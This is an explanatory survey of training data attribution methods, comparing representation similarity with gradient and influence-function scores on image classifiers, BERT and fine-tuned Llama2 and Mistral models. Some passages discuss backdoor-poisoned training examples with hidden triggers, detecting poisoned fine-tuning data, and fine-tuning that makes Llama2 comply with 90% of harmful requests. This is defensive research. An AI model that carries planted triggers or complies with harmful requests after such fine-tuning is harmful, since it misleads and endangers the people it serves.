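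### Reading the results

Scores on raw inputs fail the randomisation test automatically because they don't use the model. The four hidden-layer scores that failed had correlations above 0.7 between the trained and the random network on at least one dataset. On MNIST, the three all-layer scores had correlations of 0.78 to 0.80. The threshold for passing is lenient, since last-layer L2 and cosine passed despite correlations of 0.62 and 0.60 on Segment.

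A score can also fail the randomisation test even though it depends on the model. A network with random weights tends to preserve the distances between its inputs. On MNIST and Segment, the nearest raw input already has the right class about nine times in ten, so training doesn't need to change those distances much. The trained and random networks may then produce similar rankings because their representations are similar. More generally, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) finds that randomisation tests and measures of faithfulness to a model's output rank explanation methods differently, and advises against choosing or discarding a method mainly on the basis of randomisation tests.

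Grad-Cos has an advantage in the identical class test because it uses the labels, through the cosine between residuals. It scored 1.00 even on a CIFAR-10 logistic regression that classified only 35% of test images correctly. A method that ignored the images and picked any training example with the predicted label would also score 1.00. Last-layer cosine doesn't use labels, so its score of 0.888 is more informative. In the networks tested, the nearest neighbour usually had the predicted label, with success rates from 0.74 on Vehicle to 1.00 on MobileNetV2, the most accurate CIFAR-10 model.

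The subclass test removes most of this advantage, because a shared label only narrows the candidates to one of the two merged groups. Hanawa and colleagues found that the cosine between residuals, used alone, did no better than chance on this test. Last-layer similarity also does worse, because a network can classify cats and aeroplanes correctly without separating them just before its output if they share a label. For MobileNetV2, last-layer cosine fell from 1.00 in the class test to 0.32 in the subclass test, while all-layer cosine fell only from 0.97 to 0.71. Grad-Cos, which also draws on the earlier layers, fell from 0.99 to 0.54.

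All-layer cosine did better than the published averages suggest. The averages for hidden-layer scores cover only the seven neural networks, because a logistic regression has no hidden layer, while the average for Grad-Cos covers all 13 models. On the seven networks alone, Grad-Cos averages 0.72 in the subclass test and all-layer cosine 0.74. A forward pass was enough to match the best gradient score, at least for finding one example from the same subclass. Neither score was reliable further down the ranking. When Hanawa and colleagues required all ten top-ranked examples to come from the right subclass, all-layer cosine succeeded for 16% of test images on MobileNetV2 and Grad-Cos for 6%.

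### Why the same few examples top every list

The influence function did badly in both class tests. On neural networks, it averaged 0.21 in the class test, where random picks would give about 0.17. In the news data, for example, one test headline reported that John Kerry had widened his lead in a California poll, and another that IBM would hire more workers. For both, the influence function ranked the same training headline first, one about a Greek judoka who had died after falling from a balcony. Grad-Cos chose a headline about a Bush–Kerry poll for the first and one about IBM's third quarter for the second.

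Grad-Dot, the Fisher kernel and the influence function are all dot products of the form $\phi(z_{\text{test}})^\top \phi(z)$. For Grad-Dot, $\phi(z)$ is the gradient $g(z)$, and for the influence function it is $H^{-1/2}g(z)$. Suppose $z_i$ is a training example that would make a good explanation and $z_j$ is one that would not. Then $z_j$ is certain to outrank $z_i$ if

$$\lVert\phi(z_i)\rVert < \lVert\phi(z_j)\rVert\,\cos\big(\phi(z_{\text{test}}), \phi(z_j)\big).$$

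Multiplying both sides by $\lVert\phi(z_{\text{test}})\rVert$ shows why. The right side becomes the score of $z_j$, and the left side becomes the highest score $z_i$ could have, which it reaches only if its vector points in the same direction as the test vector. If $\phi(z_i)$ has length 1 and $\phi(z_j)$ has length 40, a cosine of 0.03 between $\phi(z_j)$ and the test vector is enough to rank $z_j$ above $z_i$. An example with a very long vector can therefore rank first for any test case whose vector is even slightly less than 90 degrees from its own.

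On CIFAR-10, Hanawa and colleagues found that the influence function, the Fisher kernel and Grad-Dot selected only training images with extremely large norms, whatever the class of the test image. Very few training images had such large norms.

Dividing each dot product by the lengths of the two vectors removes the problem, because only the angle between them then counts. Using L2 distance also works. Since

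$$-\lVert\phi(z_{\text{test}})-\phi(z)\rVert^2 = 2\,\phi(z_{\text{test}})^\top\phi(z) - \lVert\phi(z)\rVert^2 - \lVert\phi(z_{\text{test}})\rVert^2,$$

a long training vector gains in the first term but loses more in the second. The average success rates in the identical class test show how much either change helps:

| Vector compared | Dot product | L2 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer representation | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
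| Gradient | 0.70 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Gradient with Fisher matrix | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Gradient with Hessian | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Last-layer cosine beats Grad-Dot in the class test, even though Grad-Dot uses the labels, because only cosine is normalised. Part of the gap between plain similarity and gradient scores therefore comes from normalisation rather than from gradients.

Recent papers still report this problem and still use gradient cosine to address it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports that influence functions return atypical images for many different test images, while Grad-Cos returns images that look similar to the test image. *Influcoder* (2026) trains a small encoder to reproduce a language model's gradient rankings, and uses gradient cosine so that examples with large gradients don't get too much weight.

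### The relative influence function

The cosine in the last row of the table is the relative influence function, which *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) derived by asking a different question. Influence functions rank training examples by how much the test loss would change if each example's weight changed by a given amount. An outlier ranks high because changing its weight shifts the whole model, including the test prediction. *RelatIF* instead ranks examples by how much each would change the test loss if all were allowed the same total effect on the model.

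If example $z_i$ gets an extra weight $\epsilon$, the parameters move by about $-\epsilon H^{-1}g(z_i)$ and the test loss changes by about $-\epsilon\,\text{IF}(z_{\text{test}}, z_i)$. If the parameters may move at most a distance $\delta$, the largest permitted weight is $\delta/\lVert H^{-1}g(z_i)\rVert$. Substituting this gives a change in the test loss proportional to

$$\frac{|\text{IF}(z_{\text{test}}, z_i)|}{\lVert H^{-1}g(z_i)\rVert}.$$

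A second version limits the expected squared change in the model's loss over the data instead of the change in its parameters. It divides by $\sqrt{\text{IF}(z_i, z_i)}$, the square root of the example's influence on itself. Hanawa and colleagues tested this version. It ranks examples exactly as their cosine formula does, because the cosine formula only adds a division by the length of the test vector, which doesn't change the order.

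For a logistic regression on MNIST, Barshan and colleagues found the most helpful training example for each of 10,000 test images. The influence function returned only 2,704 different examples, and the model gave their labels an average probability of 0.17. The second version of relative influence returned 8,776, with an average probability of 0.94. In a classifier that predicts the language of a surname, the influence function returned Russian names that the model had mistaken for Japanese, such as "Bakai", as the explanation for "Vasyukov". Relative influence returned Russian names ending in "kov".

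They also retrained the logistic regression without the top-ranked example for each of 100 test images, which measures influence directly:

| Example removed | Change in test loss | Change across the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Top by influence function | 0.0106 | 0.879 |
| Top by relative influence (second version) | 0.0086 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.044 |

The right-hand column is the square root of the summed squared changes in loss over all training examples. The influence function found the examples with the largest average effect on the test image, although its lead over the relative version is within the margin of error. Removing the nearest neighbour had about half the effect. So normalisation reduced the influence on the test prediction only slightly and removed most of the side effects, while similarity alone missed much of the influence even in this simple model.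 Barshan and colleagues don't claim the relative version is better for every purpose. Someone debugging a dataset may want to see the outliers it suppresses.

### What normalisation leaves unrepaired

In Hanawa and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the relative influence function passed the class test for only 12% of test images with a small convolutional network and 13% with a logistic regression, barely above chance. The normalised Fisher kernel reached 93% and 99% on the same two models. For a logistic regression, the Hessian and the Fisher matrix are identical if the Fisher matrix averages over the model's own predicted labels. The gap therefore probably comes from how the experiment estimated or inverted the matrices, and is weak evidence about curvature itself. Barshan and colleagues had obtained visually similar CIFAR-10 images from relative influence on a network twice as large, after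 damping the Hessian (adding a constant to its diagonal, which stabilises the inverse). An unstable inverse may partly explain the influence function's low scores in Hanawa and colleagues' experiment.

One example can also top many lists for reasons other than a large norm. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, fine-tuned four music generators on 30,000 ten-second segments and scored every segment against 480 generated pieces. They calculated how much of the variation in the scores came from differences between the segments' average scores over all the pieces. If the lists had nothing in common, this share would be about 0.2%. On the larger InspireMusic model it was 40.3% for Grad-Dot and 40.1% for Grad-Cos, so normalisation hardly changed it.

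The length of a segment's gradient had almost no correlation with its average score. The pieces' gradients all pointed partly in the same direction, and a segment whose gradient also pointed that way scored well for every piece. Taking the cosine can't remove this shared direction, but weighting by curvature can at least partly remove it, because the inverse Hessian shrinks directions that many gradients have in common. The share fell to about 13% for two methods that approximate the influence function and to 4% for TRAK.

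These recurring segments did influence the models. Han and colleagues deleted the 3,000 segments with the highest averages, by Grad-Dot and by TRAK, and fine-tuned the models again. In all four models, this made the generated pieces less likely on average than deleting 3,000 random segments did. An example that appears on every list may therefore have influenced all the outputs, even if it looks like a poor explanation of any one of them.

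### Plausible examples and influential ones

Hanawa and colleagues defend the two class tests with evidence that people stop relying on an algorithm after seeing it err. An explanation from the wrong class looks like an error even when the prediction is right. That is a good reason not to show users a dog to explain a prediction of "cat", but the dog may still have influenced the prediction.

Koh and Liang compared two classifiers of dogs and fish, each trained on 900 images per class. One was Inception, an image network, with only its last layer retrained. For a fish that this model classified correctly, some of the most helpful training images were dogs. As with the 1s and 7s, the inputs to the retrained layer are never negative, so only the inverse Hessian can make an image of the other class helpful. Such a result would fail the identical class test, even though the model is a logistic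 regression on fixed features, the kind of model for which influence estimates are most trustworthy.

The other classifier was a support vector machine that compared raw pixels and behaved much like a nearest-neighbour search. Fish close to the test image mostly helped the prediction, and dogs mostly harmed it, so the class test and influence would largely agree for that model. Whether they agree for other models depends on how those models generalise, which is part of what an attribution method should reveal.

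Some later work treats a preference for the same class as a bias to correct for. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) tests methods by removing their top-ranked examples and retraining, and it restricts every method to training examples from the test example's class. It cites Hanawa and colleagues for the observation that certain methods favour that class. Without the restriction, a method could do better or worse in the comparison just because of the labels of the examples it picks.

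Visual inspection has the same weakness as the class test. In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), nearly every method retrieved training pictures of skateboarders for a generated picture of a skateboarder. These methods included general-purpose image encoders, which compare pictures without access to the model that generated the query. Top-ranked pictures that resemble the query are therefore weak evidence that the model depended on them.

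## BERT classifiers for sentiment and inference

Deleting the examples that a method ranks highest and retraining the model gives better evidence than inspecting the examples. Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran this test on two text classifiers, along with three other experiments, to find out whether influence functions are worth the extra computation or whether searching for similar training examples works as well. They call similarity "surprisingly competitive", which is a fair reading of their results, but most of the gradient scores they compared it with covered only the last layer.

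The first classifier labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Its data, SST-2, comes from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and has 6,920 training and 1,821 test sentences. The second classifier does natural language inference, which means deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Its dataset, MNLI, has 393,000 pairs, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained on a random 10,000 of them. They fine-tuned BERT for each task, training the pretrained model further on the labelled examples. Accuracy was 90.6% on SST-2 and 71.2% on MNLI.

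They compared three similarity scores (dot product, L2 distance and cosine) with five gradient scores (the influence function, its relative version, Grad-Dot, Grad-Cos and representer points). The LiSSA approximation to the inverse Hessian became less stable with every layer they added, so they computed influence over at most BERT's top five layers, and in a smaller version over only the final linear layer.

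### Rank correlations

The researchers measured the Spearman correlation between each pair of scores for 100 test and 500 training examples. This correlation is 1 if two scores put the training examples in the same order. The influence function ranked examples much as Grad-Dot did, and relative influence ranked them much as Grad-Cos did, so the Hessian made little difference. Influence over five layers agreed closely with influence over the last layer. Similarity and gradient scores agreed only modestly. The test was repeated on larger models in 2026.

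Two scores can have a modest overall correlation even when they closely agree on the examples that matter. With two classes, and leaving aside the layer's bias term, last-layer Grad-Cos is the cosine of the representations, with the sign flipped when the labels differ. On SST-2, the two scores therefore rank all the training sentences with the predicted label in the same order. They differ only in where they place sentences with the other label, but these make up about half of a random sample and so can lower the correlation.

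### Deleting the top-ranked examples

For each of 50 random test cases, Pezeshkpour and colleagues deleted the 50 or 500 training examples that a score ranked highest, retrained BERT, and recorded how much the probability of the originally predicted class fell. They had to retrain separately for each score and test case. With eight scores, two datasets and two deletion sizes, this took 1,600 fine-tuning runs, which explains why they used only 50 test cases.

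| Fall in probability | SST-2, 50 deleted | SST-2, 500 deleted | MNLI, 50 deleted | MNLI, 500 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.028 | 0.540 | 0.102 | 0.266 |
| Cosine | 0.072 | 0.430 | 0.088 | 0.306 |
| Dot product | 0.059 | 0.513 | 0.106 | 0.273 |
| Influence function | 0.054 | 0.526 | 0.042 | 0.407 |
| Relative influence function | 0.071 | 0.537 | 0.068 | 0.347 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.058 | 0.516 | 0.022 | 0.446 |
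| Grad-Cos | 0.082 | 0.528 | 0.030 | 0.279 |
| Representer points | 0.114 | 0.490 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
| Random examples | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.029 |

With 500 deletions, every score does far better than chance. On SST-2, L2 distance comes first but beats the influence function by only 0.014. On MNLI, the best similarity score trails Grad-Dot by 0.14 and the influence function by 0.10. With 50 deletions on MNLI, however, all three similarity scores beat all five gradient scores.

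If deleting 500 examples completely flips about half of the predictions and leaves the others unchanged, the average over 50 test cases has a standard error of about 0.07. Differences between methods are probably somewhat more reliable than that, because all the methods were tested on the same cases, but a difference of 0.014 is meaningless and even 0.14 isn't conclusive. Random deletions had a standard deviation of about 0.02. With a margin of two standard deviations, only the three similarity scores clearly beat random deletion at 50 examples on MNLI. On SST-2, representer points, Grad-Cos, cosine and relative influence did, while L2 distance was no better than chance.

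A group of 500 near neighbours will mostly share a label, so deleting them also changes the class balance, and random deletion doesn't control for that. The effect of the overall balance should be small. If SST-2 is split about evenly, removing 500 sentences from one class leaves that class with 46% of the remaining data, and a classifier that adjusted fully to the new proportions would lower a probability of 0.9 only to about 0.89. The balance near the test case is a bigger concern, because once the neighbours with the predicted label are gone, the remaining nearby sentences disproportionately have the other label, including any that are mislabelled. Deleting 500 random examples of the predicted class would have separated the effect of the overall balance from the effect of removing neighbours, but Pezeshkpour and colleagues don't report such a control.

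Grad-Cos may change the balance less. BERT's representations can have negative entries, so two of them can point in nearly opposite directions. If a negative review's representation is roughly opposite to the test case's, the minus signs from the opposite labels and the opposite representations cancel, and the review gets a high Grad-Cos score. Training on that review moves the last layer's weights in a direction that also supports "positive" for the test case. Cosine similarity would put the same review at the bottom. This is one possible reason Grad-Cos lowered the probability by 0.528 on SST-2 and cosine by only 0.430.

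An earlier deletion test on BERT found much smaller effects. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov removed the most helpful 10% of 10,000 training examples for each test case and averaged over five random seeds. Confidence fell by 6.0 percentage points for sentiment and 11.6 for inference, while random removals lowered it by 1.7 points for sentiment and not at all for inference. They deleted twice as many sentiment examples as Pezeshkpour and colleagues but got about a ninth of the effect. They had frozen the first eight of BERT's twelve layers and computed influence over the rest. Their 10,000 sentiment examples must also have included sentence fragments, since the data has only 6,920 full training sentences, and a fragment left in the data can partly replace a deleted sentence. Neither difference obviously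 explains a factor of nine. The size of the fall evidently depends heavily on the training setup, so methods can only be compared safely within one experiment.

In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) had already tested similarity alone by deleting training examples. They fine-tuned BERT on 1,666 inference pairs, rescaled every dimension of the representation to the same spread, and found each training example's 16 nearest neighbours by L2 distance. They then deleted the 10% of examples that appeared most often as neighbours. Accuracy fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% for random deletions, averaged over three seeds. They conclude that a prediction is highly correlated with its neighbours in the training set. But they deleted one list for the whole dataset, so the result shows that frequently retrieved examples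 matter to the model in general, not whether a given prediction depends on its own neighbours.

### Random networks and near-copies

The third experiment repeats the randomisation test, which a method passes if its rankings from a trained network correlate only weakly with those from a random one. The dot product did best, with correlations of 0.005 on SST-2 and −0.002 on MNLI, although it had failed on the smaller models used by Hanawa and colleagues.

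The two results are less contradictory than they look. Images of the same digit already resemble each other pixel by pixel, so the same images can be close in both a random network and a trained one. Two film reviews can share most of their words but differ in sentiment, so a random BERT is a poor guide to how the trained one will arrange them. All eight scores had correlations between −0.002 and 0.053 on MNLI, and the other similarity scores reached no more than 0.056 on SST-2. With correlations this small, it hardly matters which is lowest. The only sizeable values were negative: −0.296 for the influence function, −0.290 for Grad-Dot and −0.217 for representer points, all on SST-2. Pezeshkpour and colleagues take them as a sign that gradient scores without normalisation may be inferior, but they don't explain why the correlations are negative.

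A check in their appendix gives much clearer results. They used every training example as a test case and asked whether a score ranked that same example first. They then repeated this after adding, removing or replacing one random word.

| Original ranked first (%) | SST-2, exact copy | SST-2, one word removed | MNLI, exact copy | MNLI, one word removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 100 | 66.5 | 100 | 36.7 |
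| Cosine | 100 | 67.3 | 100 | 38.1 |
| Dot product | 0.73 | 0.47 | 1.30 | 3.49 |
| Relative influence function | 95.8 | 65.0 | 92.5 | 32.6 |
| Grad-Cos | 95.9 | 65.3 | 92.5 | 32.8 |
| Influence function | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Representer points | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.01 |

The dot product does best on the randomisation test but almost never finds an exact copy of the test sentence. The influence function does even worse at finding copies, because the same few examples with large gradients rank highest for every test case. L2 and cosine always find an exact copy because its vector is identical to the test sentence's. The normalised gradient scores miss 4% to 8% of copies, probably because the model misclassifies those training examples. If the copy has the model's incorrect predicted label and the original has the correct label, their last-layer gradients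 point in different directions.

Deleting 500 examples chosen by the influence function lowered SST-2 predictions by 0.526. Because the function's top ranks depend so little on the test sentence, the deletions may have damaged the classifier generally instead of removing the support for one prediction. Measuring the damage to unrelated test cases, as Barshan and colleagues did for a logistic regression, would have settled which happened. Pezeshkpour and colleagues did observe that similarity scores returned more varied top examples than gradient scores.

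### Tracing a known shortcut

Inference models trained on MNLI tend to predict entailment when the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. The HANS test set reveals this with pairs such as "The banker is in a tall building" and "The banker is tall", where every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Researchers call such a misleading pattern in the training data an artifact. Because they know the model relies on this overlap, they can check whether an attribution method finds training pairs that share it.

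Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov were the first to do this with influence functions on BERT. For every training pair, they plotted the influence score against the share of overlapping words and fitted a quadratic curve. If the model uses overlap, pairs with high overlap should be both the most helpful and the most harmful, and the curve should bend upwards. The curve did bend upwards for HANS pairs, with an average quadratic coefficient of about 0.0033, whether or not the model had predicted entailment. For ordinary MNLI pairs, the coefficient was only 0.00065. The influence scores also changed with the content of the test cases. When "not" was added to the hypotheses, the coefficient for overlap fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053, while the one for negation rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027. They caution that finding an artifact in the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient to show that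 the model uses it.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared all their scores on 1,000 HANS pairs. For the pairs that the model wrongly labelled as entailment, they measured the word overlap in the top-ranked training pair. The overlap was 0.40 for a random training pair, 0.56 for L2 and cosine, 0.55 for Grad-Cos and relative influence, 0.44 for the dot product, and 0.43 for the influence function, Grad-Dot and representer points. Averages over the top ten pairs were similar, except that representer points fell to 0.35, below the random baseline.

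As in the class tests on smaller models, normalisation affects the results but using gradients does not. The influence function's low score is harder to reconcile with the earlier paper, which found high overlap among the most influential pairs. The earlier experiment measured the shape of the curve over all training pairs, while this one measured only the top ten, where a few high-loss outliers can displace everything else. It also used gradients from four of BERT's layers in addition to the output layer.

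Pezeshkpour and colleagues also computed similarity with Sentence-BERT, a general-purpose sentence encoder that they hadn't tuned on the task. Its top pairs had overlaps of 0.38 to 0.39, no better than random. A general encoder groups sentences by topic, such as bankers. Only the fine-tuned classifier had been trained in a way that would group pairs because their premises and hypotheses share words. Similarity therefore revealed the shortcut only when it was computed from the classifier's own representations. An index built with a separate embedding model, like the one for Steerling-8B, could miss such a pattern.

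Nearest neighbours can also reveal unexpected shortcuts. Rajani and colleagues read the neighbours of misclassified examples and noticed that pairs mentioning colours clustered under "contradiction". A separate method that scores input words confirmed that the model was using the colours. Retraining on data that annotators had edited to break such patterns removed the colour shortcut but introduced another. The word "not" now occurred in about 60% of the training pairs instead of 37%, and accuracy on entailed pairs with a negation dropped by 10%.

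They also flipped 10% of the labels and flagged examples where the label of the nearest neighbour differed from the model's prediction. This found the wrong labels with a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.73. Checking examples in order of training loss required going through about 65% of the data to reach the same recall. Similarity ignores labels, but this does no harm here because the labels are used only after the search for neighbours.

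A reader shown a list of examples still has to work out what they have in common. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) planted patterns in film reviews, such as a particular adjective in every positive review, and asked nine graduate students to find them. Students who saw the top examples by relative influence identified the pattern 3.7% of the time and mostly gave up early. When the most important words in those examples were highlighted, they succeeded 47% of the time.

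The same paper compared L2 distance and relative influence as ways of choosing the examples before highlighting. On HANS, the top word occurred in both premise and hypothesis for 72% to 81% of test cases with L2 distance, but for only 38% to 40% with relative influence. On film reviews that contained a numerical rating, which the model was using as a shortcut, the best versions of the two found the rating 99% and 98% of the time. Which one did better on the reviews depended on the method used to pick out the words. The students didn't try lists chosen by similarity, so their low success rate isn't evidence for similarity.

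### The price of the scores that were tested

Computing influence over BERT's top five layers took about 5 minutes per test case on a 2015 graphics processor. Computing it over the last layer alone took less than 0.01 seconds, and computing similarity took less than 0.0001 seconds. Pezeshkpour and colleagues calculate that processing all 1,821 test sentences in SST-2 would take six days with the five-layer version and 0.2 seconds with similarity.

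But the six-day figure is for a method used only in the correlation test. The deletion, randomisation and HANS experiments all used the last-layer versions, which would need at most 18 seconds for the same 1,821 sentences. So the experiments show that similarity often matches scores that are already quick to compute. Extending this finding to the slower versions relies on the high correlation between five-layer and one-layer scores.

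In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) argue that the last layer is a poor place to measure influence, because most examples use the same weights there and push them in conflicting directions. The individual gradients are large, but they cancel, so the weights hardly move. To measure this, they divided the total length of all the gradient steps by the distance the weights actually moved. In a small news classifier, the ratio was 1,863 for the first layer, 3,126 for the third and 2,966 for the last.

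They then ranked training examples by TracIn, using one layer at a time, deleted the most helpful ones, retrained the model repeatedly and averaged the results. The probability of the correct class fell by 0.077 with first-layer gradients, 0.016 with last-layer gradients and 0.065 with gradients from all layers together. On transformer classifiers for toxic comments, news and MNLI, gradients of the word embeddings (the vectors at the bottom of the network that represent individual words) did 4 to 10 times better in the deletion test than existing methods applied to the last layer. A word's embedding gradient passes back through every layer above it, so it reflects the context as well as the word.

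Pezeshkpour and colleagues used the top five layers, far from the embeddings, so the agreement between those layers and the last one can't show that gradients from the whole network would have added nothing. Similarity performed comparably to a weak baseline. A gradient score from the bottom of the network might have clearly outperformed it, while using far less compute than an influence function because it needs no Hessian.

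### Retraining gives a different answer each time

All these deletion tests treat retraining as the truth. Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, questioned this. They trained small image networks on 1,000 handwritten 0s and 1s, changed only the random initialisation, and correlated the scores from the two runs:

| Score | Spearman correlation between runs |
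|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 |
| Influence function | 0.01 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.66 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.87 |
| Representer points | 0.91 |

So an example that mattered in one run was almost no more likely than any other to matter in the next. Changing the data order or batch size had similar effects. Averaging each score over 20 models brought Grad-Cos to 0.99 but leave-one-out only to 0.13. Karthikeyan and Søgaard conclude that leave-one-out retraining can't serve as a gold standard. They add that it misses redundant examples, such as near-copies.

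The classifiers in this experiment were 95% to 100% accurate, so removing one of a thousand images could hardly change anything, and leave-one-out scores were bound to be mostly noise. But deleting 500 selected examples causes a fall of 0.5, compared with 0.02 for random deletions, and initialisation doesn't explain a difference that large. The objection is stronger for the columns for 50 deletions, where many of the effects are about as large as the noise.

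Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) had the same problem with CIFAR-10 photographs in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*. Removing a test image's nearest neighbour and retraining changed 21% of predictions, and removing the nearest 20 changed 19%. Removing the images chosen by influence functions instead changed 23% and 21%. Removing one of 50,000 training images should rarely change a prediction, so retraining alone probably caused most of the changes. The similar results are therefore not evidence that the two methods are equally good.

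A score can be stable without being right, as a ranking by file name would be. In a second experiment, Karthikeyan and Søgaard planted images with a hidden trigger and a false label, then checked whether the scores identified them as the cause of false predictions. On handwritten letters, only TracIn and Grad-Cos did. Representer points failed even though they were among the most stable scores.

Recent work builds the randomness of training into the definition of influence. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting how the data affects the whole distribution of outputs across training runs. Some examples change this distribution drastically without moving its average. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) measures an example's influence by how well one can tell from the results whether it was in the training data. If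 the results with and without the example follow two bell curves of equal width, its influence is the distance between their centres in standard deviations, so an effect that is small compared with the usual variation between runs counts for little. Panda and colleagues estimate this distance from gradient dot products collected during a single run, and they used it to find poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B language model.

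Whether similarity is more stable than gradient scores seems to depend on the model. Karthikeyan and Søgaard didn't include plain similarity. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) did, and measured how well rankings held up across seeds and checkpoints in models pretrained on synthetic tables. Influence functions were the most stable at 0.85, followed by TracIn at 0.80, TRAK at 0.78 and representation similarity at 0.70. On the small image networks, influence functions had been the least stable.

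### IAEval

In *IAEval*, Gu, Shen and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, using the full SST-2 and MNLI datasets and two Chinese ones, ChnSentiCorp for sentiment and LCQMC for question matching. They compared the cosine of representations, last-layer Grad-Cos and representer points, but left out influence functions because of the computation they require. A pretrained model classifies many test cases correctly after seeing very few examples, so the researchers first discarded every case that models trained on 100 random examples usually got right. They then drew 100 of the remaining cases from each dataset.

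Their main test keeps the top-ranked examples instead of deleting them. They train a new model on only the top 100 and check whether it makes the same prediction as the full model.

| Same prediction as the full model (%) | SST-2 | MNLI | ChnSentiCorp | LCQMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 98.6 | 98.4 | 100 | 97.8 |
| Grad-Cos | 99.8 | 98.2 | 100 | 98.0 |
| Representer points | 99.0 | 98.4 | 93.0 | 65.0 |
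| Random examples | 28.0 | 32.6 | 55.8 | 47.4 |

A trivial method could probably match these numbers. If nearly all of the 100 examples carry the predicted label, a model trained on them will learn to give that label to everything, and the test then measures much the same thing as the identical class test. The right baseline would have been 100 random examples with the predicted label. The random examples in the table were also at a disadvantage because Gu and colleagues had already discarded the cases that models trained on random examples get right.

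In another test, they trained models on small groups of examples from different points in the ranking, to see whether only the top-ranked examples support the prediction. Cosine separated the supporting examples from the rest better than Grad-Cos on all four datasets, scoring 91.7 against 87.7 on SST-2 and 75.0 against 64.1 on LCQMC. The gap on SST-2 widened to 84.8 against 57.5 when they repeated the test with BERT. Labels may again explain the difference. The bottom of a cosine ranking holds the examples least like the test case, which mostly have another label. The bottom of a Grad-Cos ranking also holds close neighbours with a different label, and the top can hold distant examples whose two minus signs cancel.

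Gu and colleagues judge cosine the best of the three overall. Part of its advantage comes from a plausibility measure that gives higher scores to examples similar to the test case, though cosine and Grad-Cos are nearly tied on that measure. The researchers also built small training sets from the ten top-ranked examples for each of 500 test cases. RoBERTa averaged 87.5% accuracy when trained on the sets chosen by cosine and 87.1% on those chosen by Grad-Cos, compared with 90.2% on all the data. They report no result for random sets of the same size.

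Representer points reached only 41.3%, because the method selected the same few examples for many test cases. On LCQMC, pairs of only loosely similar test cases shared an average of 44% of their top 1,000 examples, compared with 1.2% for cosine and Grad-Cos. The examples with the largest residuals dominated these lists. Gu and colleagues inspected 100 of these examples and found that 26 had the wrong label, compared with 5 of 100 random examples.

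## Finding harmful, same-class and poisoned examples in fine-tuned language models

Similarity and last-layer gradient scores performed about equally well on BERT. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that similarity performed much better on chat models some sixty times larger. They fine-tuned Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. This leaves far fewer trainable parameters, so the gradients are short enough to work with.

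Their version of RepSim compares the final layer's vectors at the last token of each text. They compare its results with those of Grad-Dot, a Hessian-free score, and of LiSSA and DataInf, two approximations of the influence function. They report accuracy and coverage. Accuracy is the share of test prompts for which the top-ranked training example belongs to the expected category. If that category has k members, coverage is the share of the k top-ranked examples that belong to it.

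### Harmful examples

The first task is to find harmful training data. Li and colleagues mixed 20 harmful requests and answers with 20, 60 or 230 harmless instructions. Llama2 complied with 0.48% of held-out harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data alone, and with 90.48% after fine-tuning on a mixed set.

| Accuracy / coverage (%) | Llama2, 20 of 40 harmful | Llama2, 20 of 80 | Llama2, 20 of 250 | Mistral, 20 of 250 |
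|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepSim | 97.5 / 97.9 | 97.5 / 49.7 | 97.7 / 51.3 | 96.0 / 16.1 |
| Grad-Dot | 95.0 / 65.4 | 29.2 / 32.8 | 0.1 / 13.4 | 21.2 / 10.7 |
| LiSSA | 95.0 / 65.5 | 40.8 / 33.8 | 0.3 / 14.3 | 21.2 / 10.8 |
| DataInf | 92.5 / 58.8 | 52.5 / 24.0 | 7.3 / 13.6 | 10.0 / 10.1 |
| Chance | 50 / 50 | 25 / 25 | 8 / 8 | 8 / 8 |

Li and colleagues' claim that RepSim has a nearly 100% identification rate in all settings is true only of its accuracy. When 20 of 250 examples were harmful, the 20 that RepSim ranked highest included about ten of the harmful ones on Llama2 and three on Mistral. That is enough to alert someone that the dataset contains harmful material, but not to remove all of it.

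In the same mix, all three gradient scores did worse than chance on Llama2, and harmless examples ranked first for almost every harmful prompt. The three scores had beaten chance when harmful data made up a larger share of the mix. For a request about insider trading, Grad-Dot and LiSSA returned an explanation of linear regression, and DataInf returned advice on recycling paper. Results like these are typical of scores dominated by examples with large gradients.

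For the same request, RepSim ranked first a request about identity theft that also began "Give step-by-step instructions". The harmful requests all came from one collection and the harmless ones from another, and a small model without safety training had written the harmful answers. A score could therefore have separated the two groups by style alone.

### Classes and triggers

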